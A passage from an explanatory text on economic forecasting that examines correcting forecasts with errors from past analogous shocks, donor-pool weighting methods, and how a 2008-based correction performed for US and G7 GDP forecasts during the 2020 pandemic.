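Misaligning the two episodes can make the correction much less accurate. Suppose that in both episodes the shock lowers the series by 1, 3, 2 and 1 over four quarters, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With the right alignment, the MSFE is 2 in every quarter. A forecaster who thinks the present episode began a quarter earlier than it did will add −3, −2, −1 and 0 to the forecasts, and the MSFE will average 3.75. Without any correction it would average 4.75, so a one-quarter mistake loses almost two-thirds of the gain.

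Fitting the model only to data from before the past episode (step 4) keeps the intercept from absorbing part of the shock. If 30 normal quarters average 2 and 10 crisis quarters average −1, least squares on all 40 sets the intercept at 1.25, and the crisis residuals average −2.25 instead of −3. Ideally, the forecaster also uses the figures that statistical agencies had published by that date, though Zimic warned that changing patterns are harder to spot in them than in revised data.

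The errors in step 5 must all come from the same forecast origin. In the equilibrium-correction example, where the intercept falls by 1.5, a forecaster who moves the origin forward every quarter and forecasts one quarter ahead makes an average error of −1.5 each time. From a fixed origin, the average errors one to four quarters ahead are −1.5, −2.25, −2.63 and −2.81. A correction for a forecast four quarters ahead should use the −2.81.

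Scaling the correction matters when the level or volatility of the series differs from that in the past episode. If a company's shares fell by 6 dollars from a price of 80, the equivalent fall from a price of 40 is 3 dollars. Lundquist and Eck report that a proportional correction based on the Great Recession was applied to forecasts for spring 2020.

The forecaster can also wait for the first outcome and scale the past errors by the ratio of the new episode's first error to the past episode's first error. This ratio is unreliable because both errors contain noise. If both shocks are exactly three times the standard deviation of the noise, the ratio will be above 2 or below one half about 18 percent of the time.

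### How close the past effect has to be

Let δ be the present effect, as before, and α the effect in the past episode. The past error is α + u, where u is noise with the same variance σ² as today's noise e. After the correction, the error is

(δ + e) − (α + u) = (δ − α) + e − u

so

MSFE with the analogue = (δ − α)² + 2σ²

Without a correction it is δ² + σ². The analogue therefore helps if

(δ − α)² + σ² < δ²

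In the running example δ is −3 and σ is 1, so the gap between the two effects has to be smaller than √8, or about 2.8. Correcting the forecast with any past effect between about −5.8 and −0.2 is therefore better than leaving it uncorrected.

| Past effect | MSFE with the analogue | MSFE without correction |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 11 | 10 |
| −5 | 6 | 10 |
| −3 | 2 | 10 |
| −1 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | 11 | 10 |
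| +1 | 18 | 10 |

If the shock is large relative to the noise, correcting the forecast by the past effect improves it as long as that effect has the same sign as the present one and is less than about twice its size. A past effect of the opposite sign always makes the forecast worse.

The range of past effects that improve the forecast is narrower for smaller shocks. If the present effect is −1.5 standard deviations, the past effect must be between about −2.6 and −0.4 for the correction to help. If the present effect is only one standard deviation, even an exact match leaves the forecast's accuracy unchanged on average, as does a residual-based correction.

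The event may also have no effect, for example because a government rescues the bank. The arithmetic is the same as for a shock that may not last, so in the running example an analogue of the right size is worthwhile only if the probability of an effect is above 5/9.

### Once the first error is in

Suppose the shift is lasting and the forecaster has seen one outcome since the break. Adding the latest error to the forecast gives an MSFE of 2σ². Adding one error from a past episode gives the same MSFE if the past shift exactly equals the present one, and a higher MSFE otherwise, because both errors contain the same amount of noise but only the latest is certain to contain the right shift.

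The analogue can still win for a while if the forecaster has measured the past effect more precisely. If the past shift also lasted, the forecaster can average m errors from that episode and compare the result with an average of n current errors. The analogue is better if

(δ − α)² < σ²(1/n − 1/m)

With four past errors and one current error, the past errors give the better correction only if the gap between the two episodes' mean errors is below 0.87 standard deviations. After four current errors, the past errors no longer have an advantage.

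The advantage of analogues lasts longer when the effect of the shock changes with the horizon. Suppose a shock lowers the series by 3 in period 101, 2 in period 102, 1 in period 103 and nothing in period 104. After observing period 101, a forecaster predicts the next three periods. The table gives the MSFE of a forecast without correction, one corrected by the full latest error at every horizon, and two corrected with analogues. One analogue is a past episode with the same effects as this shock, and the other is an episode with effects of the same shape but 1.5 times as large.

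| Period | No correction | Latest error | Same-sized analogue | Larger analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 103 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 104 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

The residual-based correction wrongly treats the fall as lasting. The larger analogue does much better because its shape is right, even though its size is wrong. A forecaster could get the same shape by tapering the latest error, but past episodes are one of the few sources of evidence on how fast to taper it. By period 104 the uncorrected forecast is best, since the effect has ended and the analogue adds only noise.

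### Averaging several donor episodes

A forecaster with a single analogue cannot tell how much such effects vary. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, develop a version for several donor episodes. They fit a regression to each donor series, with an extra variable that equals 1 in the period after the shock and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient is the estimated effect of the shock on that donor. If the sample ends in that period, the least-squares coefficient equals the error the model would have made forecasting that period from earlier data, as in step 5. Lin and Eck then add a weighted average of the donors' effects to the forecast for the series of interest.

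Suppose the effects vary around a common mean μ with variance τ², and the present effect comes from the same distribution. A simple average of J independent donors estimates μ with variance (τ² + σ²)/J. This gives

MSFE without correction = μ² + τ² + σ²

MSFE with correction = τ² + σ² + (τ² + σ²)/J

The correction helps on average if

μ² > (τ² + σ²)/J

that is, if the mean effect is larger than the standard error of the donors' average. (Lin and Eck's formula for a simple average divides τ² by J², apparently a slip, since their formula for general weights gives τ²/J when the weights are equal.) The next table uses a mean effect of −3 and noise with standard deviation 1.

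| Standard deviation of effects | No correction | 1 donor | 5 donors | 20 donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 19 | 20 | 12 | 10.5 |

When effects vary as much as in the bottom row, correcting with a single donor makes the forecast slightly worse on average, while using five donors makes it much better. More donors improve the estimate of the mean effect, but they give no information about how the present episode will differ from that mean, so the MSFE never falls below τ² + σ². With one donor, adding only part of the effect is better. In the bottom row, adding 47 percent of it gives an MSFE of 14.7.

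Lin and Eck also simulated the method, running each setting 30 times. The table shows their results for ten donors, an average effect of about 52 and noise with a standard deviation of 10. The middle columns give the average distance between forecast and outcome. The matched weights are larger for donors whose measured features resemble the target's.

| Standard deviation of effects | No correction | Equal weights | Matched weights | Correct decisions |
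|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 91% |
| 25 | 51.2 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 74% |
| 50 | 57.8 | 40.5 | 46.9 | 57% |
| 100 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 88.8 | 51% |

The last column comes from a check that the forecaster can run before seeing the outcome. It takes a donor out of the pool, treats it as the series to forecast, and tests whether the remaining donors would have led to the right decision about whether to correct the forecast. The figures are for equal weights. When effects varied little, the decision was right about nine times in ten, but when they varied most it was no better than chance. More donors made the decisions more reliable, but Lin and Eck found no evidence that they made the forecasts more accurate.

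### Weighting donors by similarity

Equal weights are a poor choice if the size of the effect depends on circumstances that the forecaster can observe. Suppose the effect is −1 in calm markets, where an index of financial stress is 0, and −5 when the index is 2, with a straight line in between. If the index is 0.5 today, the effect should be −2. The average of one calm and one stressed donor is −3, but weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce both today's index and the right effect:

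0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−5) = −2

With more donors and more features, a computer searches for the weights that bring the donors' weighted average features as close as possible to today's. Lin and Eck borrowed the idea from synthetic control, which estimates the effect of a policy by comparing the place that adopted it with a weighted average of places that did not. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the correction always lies between the smallest and the largest donor effect, even when today's shock is worse than any donor's. If the stress index is 3 today, all the weight goes to the stressed donor and the correction is −5, although the straight line implies −7.

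Matching can also concentrate the weight on a few donors, which makes the correction noisier. The variance then contains the sum of the squared weights instead of 1/J. Weights of 0.637 and 0.363, with zero for three other donors, give a sum of 0.54, so the correction is about as noisy as a simple average of 1.9 donors. In simulations where the effects did not depend on the features, Lin and Eck found that matched weights were often worse than a simple average.

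### ConocoPhillips in March 2020

Lin and Eck's main example is the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips. Over the weekend of 7–8 March 2020, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC began a price war, and several US states declared emergencies over the coronavirus. The last price before the shock was Friday's, and they aimed to forecast Monday's close. They used five donor episodes for the same share: four days of financial trouble in 2008, including the collapses of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and an OPEC decision in November 2014 that pushed down oil prices. The estimated effects, in 2020 dollars per share, were −0.92, −7.06, −5.78, −6.40 and −4.21.

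Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, repeated the exercise with a package for the statistics program R that automates the method. The baseline model added the average daily change over the previous 30 trading days to Friday's price. The package matched donors on the stock market, oil prices, the dollar, the Treasury bill rate and expected stock-market volatility. It gave 64 percent of the weight to the 2014 episode, 36 percent to late September 2008 and nothing to the rest. The actual price was 34.07 dollars.

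| Forecast | Price | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.73 | −10.66 |
| Equal weights | 39.75 | −5.68 |
| Matched weights | 39.11 | −5.04 |
| Supply and demand effects added together | 33.18 | +0.89 |
| Supply and demand effects, each multiplied by 0.9 | 34.33 | −0.26 |

The correction from the donors roughly halved the error. But the unadjusted error was −10.66, so any correction between 0 and −21.3 would have reduced it. This one case is therefore weak evidence for the particular donors or weights, and mostly shows that the forecaster was right to expect a large fall. Matched weights gave an error 64 cents smaller than equal weights here, but 7 cents larger in the 2020 paper, which used slightly different models and a different matching date.

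The donors' effects were also all smaller than the fall they were meant to predict, which Lin and Eck note was the company's largest price shock by a wide margin. Even the largest effect, −7.06, was well short of the fall, so no set of non-negative weights adding up to one could have closed the gap.

The method in the last two rows of the table avoids this by splitting the donors into two pools, one for the 2014 supply shock and one for the four days in 2008, which represent weak demand. It estimates an effect from each pool and adds the two, assuming that both mechanisms were at work in March 2020. The correction is −11.56 dollars, more than twice the one with equal weights. The idea is sensible, but Wang and Eck describe the pools as the analyst's interpretation and the factor of 0.9 as a sensitivity setting, not an estimate. They also warn that the matching problem within the pools has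 too few donors to identify separate supply and demand effects. The forecaster's decision to treat March 2020 as two simultaneous shocks improved the forecast much more than the choice of weights did.

The five effects also allow a rough leave-one-out check, in which the average of the other four donors' effects serves as the correction for each donor. This correction reduces the error for four of the five donors but makes it much larger for the March 2008 episode, whose effect was less than a dollar. The average squared error falls from 28.5 to 7.5. The donors' average, −4.87, is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it meets the condition for averaging. But three of the five episodes come from the same month. Researchers also remember these dates because something dramatic happened on them, and a forecaster who uses only memorable episodes will tend to overestimate the effect of the next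 one.

### Tests on an election and a product launch

The same method can correct a forecast of volatility, which measures how much a price is likely to move in either direction. Lundquist and Eck used it to forecast the volatility of a fund of American financial shares on the day after the 2016 US presidential election. They started with a GARCH model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and the square of yesterday's surprise. They then added a correction to the model's intercept, using the elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 as donors.

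Matching gave nearly equal weight to the 2004 and 2012 elections and almost none to 2008, when markets were in crisis. The corrected forecast was far closer to the realised volatility than the uncorrected one. A simple average did worse than matching because it gave 2008 a third of the weight.

Lundquist and Eck then added the Brexit referendum as a fourth donor and repeated the forecast 50 times, each time leaving out at most one donor and at most one matching variable. All 50 beat the uncorrected forecast, but the largest forecast loss was more than ten times the second largest. It came from leaving out both the 2012 election and the fund's own data.

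Wang and Eck tried three donor pools for the same fund on the same day. They measured the outcome by the squared daily return, a noisy measure of volatility. The squared return was 1.75 thousandths, equivalent to a move of about 4.2 percent, while the uncorrected variance forecast was 0.07 thousandths, equivalent to a typical move of 0.8 percent.

| Donor pool | Matched weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
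| 2012 election and two Brexit episodes | 1.52 | 1.31 |
| Elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| All three elections and three Brexit episodes | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Every corrected forecast was closer to the outcome than the uncorrected one, but the highest corrected forecast was more than six times the lowest. The elections-only pool has the same donors that Lundquist and Eck used, but it produced the smallest corrections, and matching made them smaller still. Wang and Eck used fewer matching variables and a different measure of the outcome, so the results are not directly comparable. With only a handful of donors, such choices can affect the forecast more than the method does.

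The published version of Lin and Eck's paper (2021) added a test on Apple shares. Wang and Eck adapted the test to forecast the closing price on 11 November 2020, around the release of new MacBooks. The donors were three Apple event days between 2017 and 2019. The baseline forecast was 116.05 dollars, equal weights raised it to 116.93 and matched weights to 117.13, and the shares closed at 119.49. Both corrections moved the forecast in the right direction, but the better one removed less than a third of the error.

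### What the method leaves to the forecaster

In all these tests, the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose the donors, and each test covers a single day. Wang and Eck present their tests as illustrations of the software, not as evidence that donors generally improve forecasts, and recommend testing the method at many forecast origins. They also found that a correction that helped one baseline model did not necessarily help another. Lin and Eck's proofs cover only one-step forecasts from autoregressive models, so they do not guarantee gains for the volatility models or for longer horizons.

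Choosing donors still takes judgement. Lundquist and Eck advise against collecting many episodes and letting the computer pick, because a donor has to be a similar kind of event as well as numerically similar. The software cannot check the kind of event, and it does not check whether the matching data were available at the forecast origin. Lin and Eck's original version matches on variables dated the same day as the outcome, which the forecaster would have to know in advance or forecast separately. Wang and Eck's version matches on data up to the last day before the shock. According to the manual (Wang and Eck, 2026, *Donor-Adjusted Post-Shock Forecasting*), the user supplies that date for every episode and the number of periods over which to estimate each donor's effect.

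That number matters because the package estimates a single effect per donor and adds the same weighted average of those effects to the forecast at every horizon. Suppose a donor's effect was −3, −2, −1 and 0 over four periods. With a one-period window, the correction is −3 throughout, and the average errors for an identical new shock are 0, +1, +2 and +3. With a four-period window, the correction is about −1.5 and the average errors are about −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. The seven-step procedure avoids both sets of errors by recording a separate error for each horizon. Lundquist and Eck suggest basing the correction's duration on how long the donors' shocks lasted, but leave open how well that would work.

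## The 2008 financial crisis as a template for 2020

The fullest published use of an analogue correction covers three years of GDP. In *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) calculated the errors that a set of models would have made during the 2008 financial crisis and the recovery from it, then added those errors to the same models' forecasts for the pandemic. They also tried averaging forecasts across models, adding terms for past errors, and similarity weighting, and concluded that the analogue correction seemed to work best for the United States. The journal version (Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2022) keeps that conclusion, which rests mainly on one quarter. Data for the later quarters now allow a longer test.

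### The models

GDP figures are quarterly, but many other indicators are monthly, and in early 2020 the months differed enormously. US industrial production fell by 0.49 percent in January, rose by 0.46 percent in February and fell by 5.55 percent in March. A mixed-frequency model explains quarterly GDP growth by the monthly values of an indicator:

GDP growth = c + b·(w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂) + e

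Here x₀ is the indicator in the latest month, x₁ is its value a month earlier, and so on, and the weights w add up to one. In the most common version, the weights follow a smooth curve with two parameters. One such curve gives 39 percent of the weight to the latest month, 24 percent to the month before and 15 percent to the month before that. An unrestricted version estimates a separate coefficient for each month.

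Foroni and her co-authors used eleven models of this kind, some of which also included past GDP growth or past errors. Each model had one indicator at a time, from a list of six:

- industrial production
- employment
- the credit spread, which is the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year Treasury bonds
- the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility
- the PMI, a survey of purchasing managers
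- the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)

The models were estimated on data from 1960 to 2019, with a separate equation for each horizon, and the forecasts for each indicator were averaged across models. The forecast origin was the end of April 2020, just before the release of the first official GDP figure for the first quarter. GDP data were available up to the end of 2019 and the indicators up to March 2020, so the models gave a nowcast for the first quarter and forecasts for every quarter up to the end of 2022.

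### Aligning 2020 with 2008

To calculate the correction, Foroni and her co-authors made forecasts with the same models, using GDP up to the second quarter of 2008 and the indicators up to September 2008. They recorded each model's error at each horizon from the third quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2011, and added it without scaling to the same model's forecast at the same horizon. They added the error for the third quarter of 2008 to the nowcast for the first quarter of 2020, the error for the fourth quarter of 2008 to the forecast for the second quarter of 2020, and so on.

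The American recession officially began in December 2007, but the analogue starts in the third quarter of 2008 because circumstances then were closer to those of early 2020. Industrial production fell by 4.4 percent in September 2008, at the end of the quarter, much as it did in March 2020, and GDP began its long decline in that quarter. According to the GDP levels in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Real Gross Domestic Product*, GDP fell at an annual rate of 1.7 percent in the first quarter of 2008 and then grew at 2.4 percent in the second. An analogue that started at the official peak would therefore have matched the worst quarter of the pandemic with a quarter of growth. Starting in the third quarter matched it with the fourth quarter of 2008, when GDP fell at an annual rate of 8.5 percent.

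They used revised data for 2008 rather than the figures available at the time, because they wanted to correct present forecasts with the best information. A forecaster in 2008, working from the original figures, would have made somewhat different errors.

The 2008 errors came from models estimated on data from before the crisis, but the data used to estimate the 2020 models include it. If the 2020 coefficients already reflect part of what the models missed in 2008, the correction counts that part twice.

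### The case for the analogy

The introduction to the first version, of June 2020, barely explains why 2008 should resemble 2020, but the November version gives several reasons. Both collapses were very large by modern standards, and the Great Recession was the closest event in recent decades in the size of its supply and demand shocks. Uncertainty also rose sharply in both, with the VIX and a broader measure of economic uncertainty reaching similar peaks. Uncertainty makes firms postpone investment and hiring, and households postpone large purchases. Interest rates were again close to zero, so Foroni and her co-authors expected further monetary stimulus to have less effect and the recovery to be slower.

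They also listed differences between the two crises. The causes were unrelated, and the pandemic hit services much harder. Credit conditions deteriorated less in 2020, possibly because the Federal Reserve reacted quickly. Business and consumer confidence did not fall as low, and the policy response was faster and stronger.

Foroni and her co-authors also chose the 2008 crisis because most of the models' forecasts had underestimated the depth of that recession and overestimated the speed of the recovery. They expected the same errors in 2020. They could not test the correction on the financial crisis, because they found no comparable earlier episode. The Great Depression was severe enough, but the economy of the 1930s was too different.

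### Nowcasts for the first quarter of 2020

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated growth at −4.8 percent in *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020). The table gives the average nowcast for each indicator. All figures are annual rates in percent. The 2008 errors column shows the difference between the corrected and uncorrected nowcasts.

| Indicator | Uncorrected | Error in 2008Q3 | Corrected | Similarity-weighted |
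|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.33 | +0.79 | −0.54 | −4.22 |
| Employment | 1.98 | −1.07 | 0.91 | −0.63 |
| Credit spread | −0.43 | −2.48 | −2.91 | 1.23 |
| VIX | −0.34 | −4.32 | −4.66 | −7.56 |
| PMI | 2.06 | −3.51 | −1.45 | −0.67 |
| NFCI | 2.99 | −3.93 | −0.94 | −0.58 |
| Average absolute error | 5.6 | | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The correction moved five of the six nowcasts closer to the outcome and reduced the average absolute error by a little over 40 percent. It made the sixth, based on industrial production, worse. GDP fell at an annual rate of 2.17 percent in the third quarter of 2008, but the industrial production models had nowcast a fall of about 3 percent, so their average error was positive. The correction therefore added 0.79 points to their 2020 nowcast, which was already about 3.5 points too high.

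For the other five indicators, the 2008 errors had the right sign but were too small. For the credit spread, for example, the required shift was −4.4 and the 2008 errors gave −2.5. The shift was almost as large as required only for the VIX models.

The similarity-weighted nowcasts come from the same models, re-estimated only on the crisis and its aftermath, the 15 quarters from the start of 2008 to the third quarter of 2011. They too were closer than the uncorrected ones for five of the six indicators, and the one based on industrial production missed by only 0.6 points. But the nowcast based on the credit spread moved the wrong way, and the one based on the VIX overshot by 2.8 points. An unrestricted model with twelve monthly lags and an intercept has 13 coefficients, so it can fit 15 observations almost perfectly and still forecast badly. When Foroni and her co-authors used a longer window,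 from 2002 to 2013, similarity weighting changed most of the forecasts much less.

On average, the analogue correction was 0.4 points more accurate than similarity weighting in this quarter. With six indicators and one outcome, that difference is too small to rank the two methods. Foroni and her co-authors also acknowledge that judging methods only in extreme periods can favour ones that work badly on average.

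The same exercise was repeated for US business investment, which fell at an annual rate of 8.2 percent in the first quarter of 2020. The uncorrected nowcast based on industrial production was almost exactly right, and the corrected one was about as accurate.

### Why the corrected forecasts agreed with each other

Before the correction, forecasts based on the PMI and the NFCI showed no downturn, while those based on industrial production and the VIX showed a clear one. Foroni and her co-authors measured agreement among the forecasts with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in a set of series. That pattern explained 65 percent of the variation in the forecasts before the correction and over 94 percent after it.

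The correction produces some of this agreement by construction. Let F₂₀₂₀ be a model's forecast for some quarter of the pandemic, F₂₀₀₈ its forecast for the matching quarter of the financial crisis, and Y₂₀₀₈ the outcome then. The corrected forecast is

F₂₀₂₀ + (Y₂₀₀₈ − F₂₀₀₈) = Y₂₀₀₈ + (F₂₀₂₀ − F₂₀₀₈)

The correction adds a model's 2008 error to its 2020 forecast, so every corrected forecast includes the same 2008 outcome, Y₂₀₀₈. If a model gives the same forecast in both crises, its corrected forecast is exactly Y₂₀₀₈, however good or bad the model is. Suppose growth was −2 in 2008, and one model had forecast 2 and another −3. Their errors are −4 and +1. If they forecast 1 and −3 for 2020, the corrected forecasts are −3 and −2. The correction reduces the gap between the models from 4 points to 1. If growth turns out to be −30, both miss by at least 27 points.

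The rise to 94 percent is evidence that the models differed from one another in 2020 in much the same way as in 2008, which is how Foroni and her co-authors interpret it. It provides no evidence about whether GDP would behave as it did after 2008. A forecaster who took the narrow range of corrected forecasts as a measure of uncertainty would have been far too confident.

### Corrected professional forecasts for the rest of 2020

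Foroni and her co-authors also applied the correction to forecasts that others had made by the end of the first quarter of 2020. It changed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff's nowcast for the first quarter from 1.68 to −1.44 and their forecast for the second quarter from 0.27 to −11.01. The correction was also applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers all four quarters of 2020 and so allows a check beyond the first quarter.

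BEA first published figures for the later quarters in its advance estimates of July 2020, October 2020 and January 2021, and has since revised them. The current figures below combine 2019 levels from FRED with data from Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*, a copy of the official series that runs to the third quarter of 2026. The two sources are comparable because BEA's recent annual updates did not change the 2019 levels or the base year for prices. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) revised data from the start of 2020, and the revisions described in BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) begin with the first quarter of 2021.

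The table compares the survey's median forecast with the outcomes. The errors use the first releases.

| Quarter | First release | Current figure | Survey median | Corrected median | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020Q1 | −4.8 | −5.2 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −6.5 | −3.1 |
| 2020Q2 | −32.9 | −28.0 | 2.1 | −7.4 | −35.0 | −25.5 |
| 2020Q3 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 2.0 | −4.1 | +31.1 | +37.2 |
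| 2020Q4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.1 | −0.6 | +1.9 | +4.6 |

The correction improved the survey forecast in the first two quarters and worsened it in the next two. In the second quarter, it removed only about 9 of the 35 points by which the survey forecast was too high. In the third, GDP rebounded at a rate of more than 30 percent while the correction was still subtracting 6 points. Over the four quarters, the correction lowered the MSFE by 8 percent measured against first releases and by 3 percent against current figures, but both forecasts were so far off that the gain is of little use.

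The corrected forecasts look better if the aim is to forecast the level of GDP instead of its growth rate. On current data, GDP in the fourth quarter of 2020 was 0.9 percent below its level a year earlier. The survey median implied a rise of 2.0 percent and the corrected median a fall of 3.4 percent, so the survey median was 2.9 points too high and the corrected median 2.5 points too low. In the third quarter, the survey median was 3.5 points too high and the corrected median 1.3 points too low. The corrected median was closer to the actual level in all four quarters because, although it missed both the collapse and the rebound, it put GDP below its starting point, where GDP remained throughout 2020.

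### Annual forecasts for the G7

For each of the G7 countries, Foroni and her co-authors also reported the lowest, median and highest annual forecast across their models and indicators. The table gives the medians and the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2020 forecasts, in percent. The G7 row is a simple average of the seven countries.

| Country | 2020 uncorrected | 2020 corrected | 2020 similarity | 2020 IMF | 2021 uncorrected | 2021 corrected | 2021 similarity | 2021 IMF |
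|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.80 | −4.31 | −1.11 | −4.3 | 2.92 | 2.08 | 3.11 | 3.1 |
| Germany | −3.10 | −6.03 | −2.84 | −6.0 | 2.15 | 4.68 | 1.86 | 4.2 |
| France | −8.50 | −2.68 | 1.35 | −9.8 | −1.05 | 2.51 | −1.62 | 6.0 |
| Italy | −7.83 | −4.49 | −18.91 | −10.6 | 1.70 | 2.05 | −8.64 | 5.2 |
| United Kingdom | −0.35 | −6.20 | 1.12 | −9.8 | 0.88 | 3.87 | 2.07 | 5.9 |
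| Japan | 0.52 | −9.90 | −0.45 | −5.3 | 0.68 | 4.46 | −0.37 | 2.3 |
| Canada | −0.17 | −3.72 | −0.58 | −7.1 | 2.51 | 3.54 | 0.78 | 5.2 |
| G7 | −3.03 | −5.33 | −3.06 | −7.6 | 1.40 | 3.31 | −0.40 | 4.6 |

For 2020, the correction moved the median closer to the IMF's October figure in five countries and further from it in France and Italy. Industrial production had fallen by 18 percent in France and 33 percent in Italy in March alone, so the uncorrected forecasts for both countries were very low, and the correction raised them. Similarity weighting gave an extreme forecast of −18.91 percent for Italy. Foroni and her co-authors attribute this to Italy's especially poor recovery after the financial crisis, which dominates the data used for re-estimation.

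They noted that by October the IMF's forecasts had moved much closer to their corrected medians. For the United States the two were practically identical, at −4.3 percent for 2020. Both were too pessimistic, since BEA's first estimate for the year was −3.5 percent, as the trade publication MDM reported in *Real U.S. GDP Up 4% in 4Q According to Advance Estimate*. The current figures are −2.1 percent for 2020 and +6.2 percent for 2021.

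| US forecast | Error for 2020, first release | Error for 2020, current | Error for 2021, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected median | −1.7 | −0.3 | +3.3 |
| Corrected median | +0.8 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
| Similarity-weighted median | −2.4 | −1.0 | +3.1 |

Of the three forecasts for 2020, the corrected one was closest to the first release of the data, but the uncorrected one is closest to the current figure. For 2021 the corrected forecast was the least accurate of the three. GDP in 2021 was 4.0 percent above its 2019 level, whereas the uncorrected medians imply a rise of 1.1 percent and the corrected medians a fall of 2.3 percent.

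These comparisons assume that the forecasts refer to growth between calendar-year averages, as the IMF's do. Foroni and her co-authors call them "average yearly forecasts", which could also mean the average of the four quarterly rates. The matching outcomes would then be the changes from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, −0.9 percent in 2020 and +5.8 percent in 2021, and the uncorrected median would be closer in both years. (Their text gives −8.49 to −3.65 percent as the range of corrected US forecasts for 2021, but in their table these are the figures for 2020. The range for 2021 is −0.50 to 4.47 percent.)

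Like the forecasts based on the 2008 analogue, other forecasts for 2021 were pessimistic. In October 2020, with the rebound already under way, the IMF forecast US growth of 3.1 percent for 2021, and Consensus Economics' survey of forecasters gave 3.7 percent. Even the highest corrected forecast was 1.7 percentage points too low.

### When GDP regained its pre-pandemic level

The date of recovery is the clearest test of the forecasts at later horizons. With industrial production as the indicator, virtually all the uncorrected models forecast that GDP would return to its late-2019 level during 2021, and the most pessimistic put the return in the first quarter of 2022. With employment, nearly all put it before the end of 2020. The corrected forecasts based on either indicator put the recovery after the end of 2022, a result also stressed in the paper's summary on the economics site VoxEU.

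In July 2021, Reuters reported in *US economy returns to pre-pandemic level; labor market healing* that GDP had passed its earlier peak in the second quarter of that year. BEA had estimated that GDP fell at an annual rate of 19.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, or about 10.1 percent over the two quarters. By September 2025 it had revised the annual rate to 17.4 percent, or a drop of about 9.1 percent. On current data, GDP regained its late-2019 level in the first quarter of 2021, exceeding it by 0.5 percent.

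The corrected forecasts therefore put GDP's return to its pre-pandemic level at least seven quarters too late, judged by the first data releases, and at least eight by current data. The uncorrected forecasts based on industrial production got the year right, and most of those based on employment were a quarter or two early by current data. By the end of 2022, GDP was 6.1 percent above its pre-pandemic level, so any forecast that still had it below that level was too low by more than 6 percent.

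Foroni and her co-authors show the quarterly paths only in charts. Judging by their formula for the corrected forecast, the path that GDP followed after the second quarter of 2008 is a simple stand-in for them. The next table compares this path with steady growth of 2 percent a year, about what professional forecasters expected for 2020 before they allowed for the pandemic. Levels are in percent relative to the last quarter before the fall, on current data.

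| Quarter | Actual GDP | 2 percent growth | 2008 path | Error, 2 percent growth | Error, 2008 path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020Q1 | −1.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 2020Q2 | −9.1 | 1.0 | −2.7 | −10.1 | −6.4 |
| 2020Q3 | −2.0 | 1.5 | −3.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| 2020Q4 | −0.9 | 2.0 | −4.0 | −2.9 | +3.1 |
| 2021Q1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −3.6 | −2.0 | +4.1 |
| 2021Q2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −0.8 | +4.8 |
| 2021Q4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 | +6.0 |
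| 2022Q2 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | +4.6 |
| 2022Q4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +5.6 |

The 2008 path was closer to the outcome than the steady-growth forecast, which ignored the pandemic, for the first three quarters but not after that. Over all twelve quarters, the 2008 path had an MSFE of 22, twice that of steady growth. The actual corrected forecasts based on industrial production and employment ended even lower than the 2008 path, which regained its starting level in the tenth quarter, because they did not regain theirs within twelve.

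### What the analogy got right and wrong

The analogy with 2008 correctly implied that most of the models' first nowcasts would be too high and that GDP would still be below its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2020. A forecaster who used it in April 2020 to correct forecasts for the next two or three quarters would have done better than one who made no correction.

The 2008 template was wrong about the shape of the 2020 recession. After 2008, GDP fell for four quarters and needed ten to regain its peak. In 2020 it fell for two quarters, much further, and needed five. Scaling up the 2008 errors would not have solved this. Once the first-quarter figure was out, a forecaster could have multiplied the remaining corrections to the survey median by 1.95, the ratio of the survey's first-quarter error to the correction for that quarter. The second-quarter error would have shrunk from −25.5 to −16.6,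 but the third-quarter error would have grown from +37.2 to +42.9. A larger correction makes the forecast of a rebound worse if the earlier episode had no comparable rebound.

The two recessions had different causes. In 2008 lenders and borrowers had to repair their finances, which took years. In 2020 governments and frightened customers stopped activity that could resume once restrictions eased, as household consumption did in Norway after the lockdowns. Reuters attributed the American recovery to government aid and vaccinations, which let people spend on goods and travel again. In April 2020 nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive or how much aid would follow, so a forecaster could not have predicted exactly when the recovery would come.

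But some evidence for a faster recovery than after 2008 was already available. In the November paper, Foroni and her co-authors list better credit conditions and a stronger and quicker policy response among the differences between the two crises. Their correction allowed for neither, because it added the full 2008 error at every horizon up to the end of 2022. By November, BEA had also published first estimates for the second and third quarters of 2020. Foroni and her co-authors describe the analogy as informative "at least for 2020Q1", and they did not use the two newer figures to check or shorten the correction.

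## How forecasters choose analogies and how their adjustments have performed

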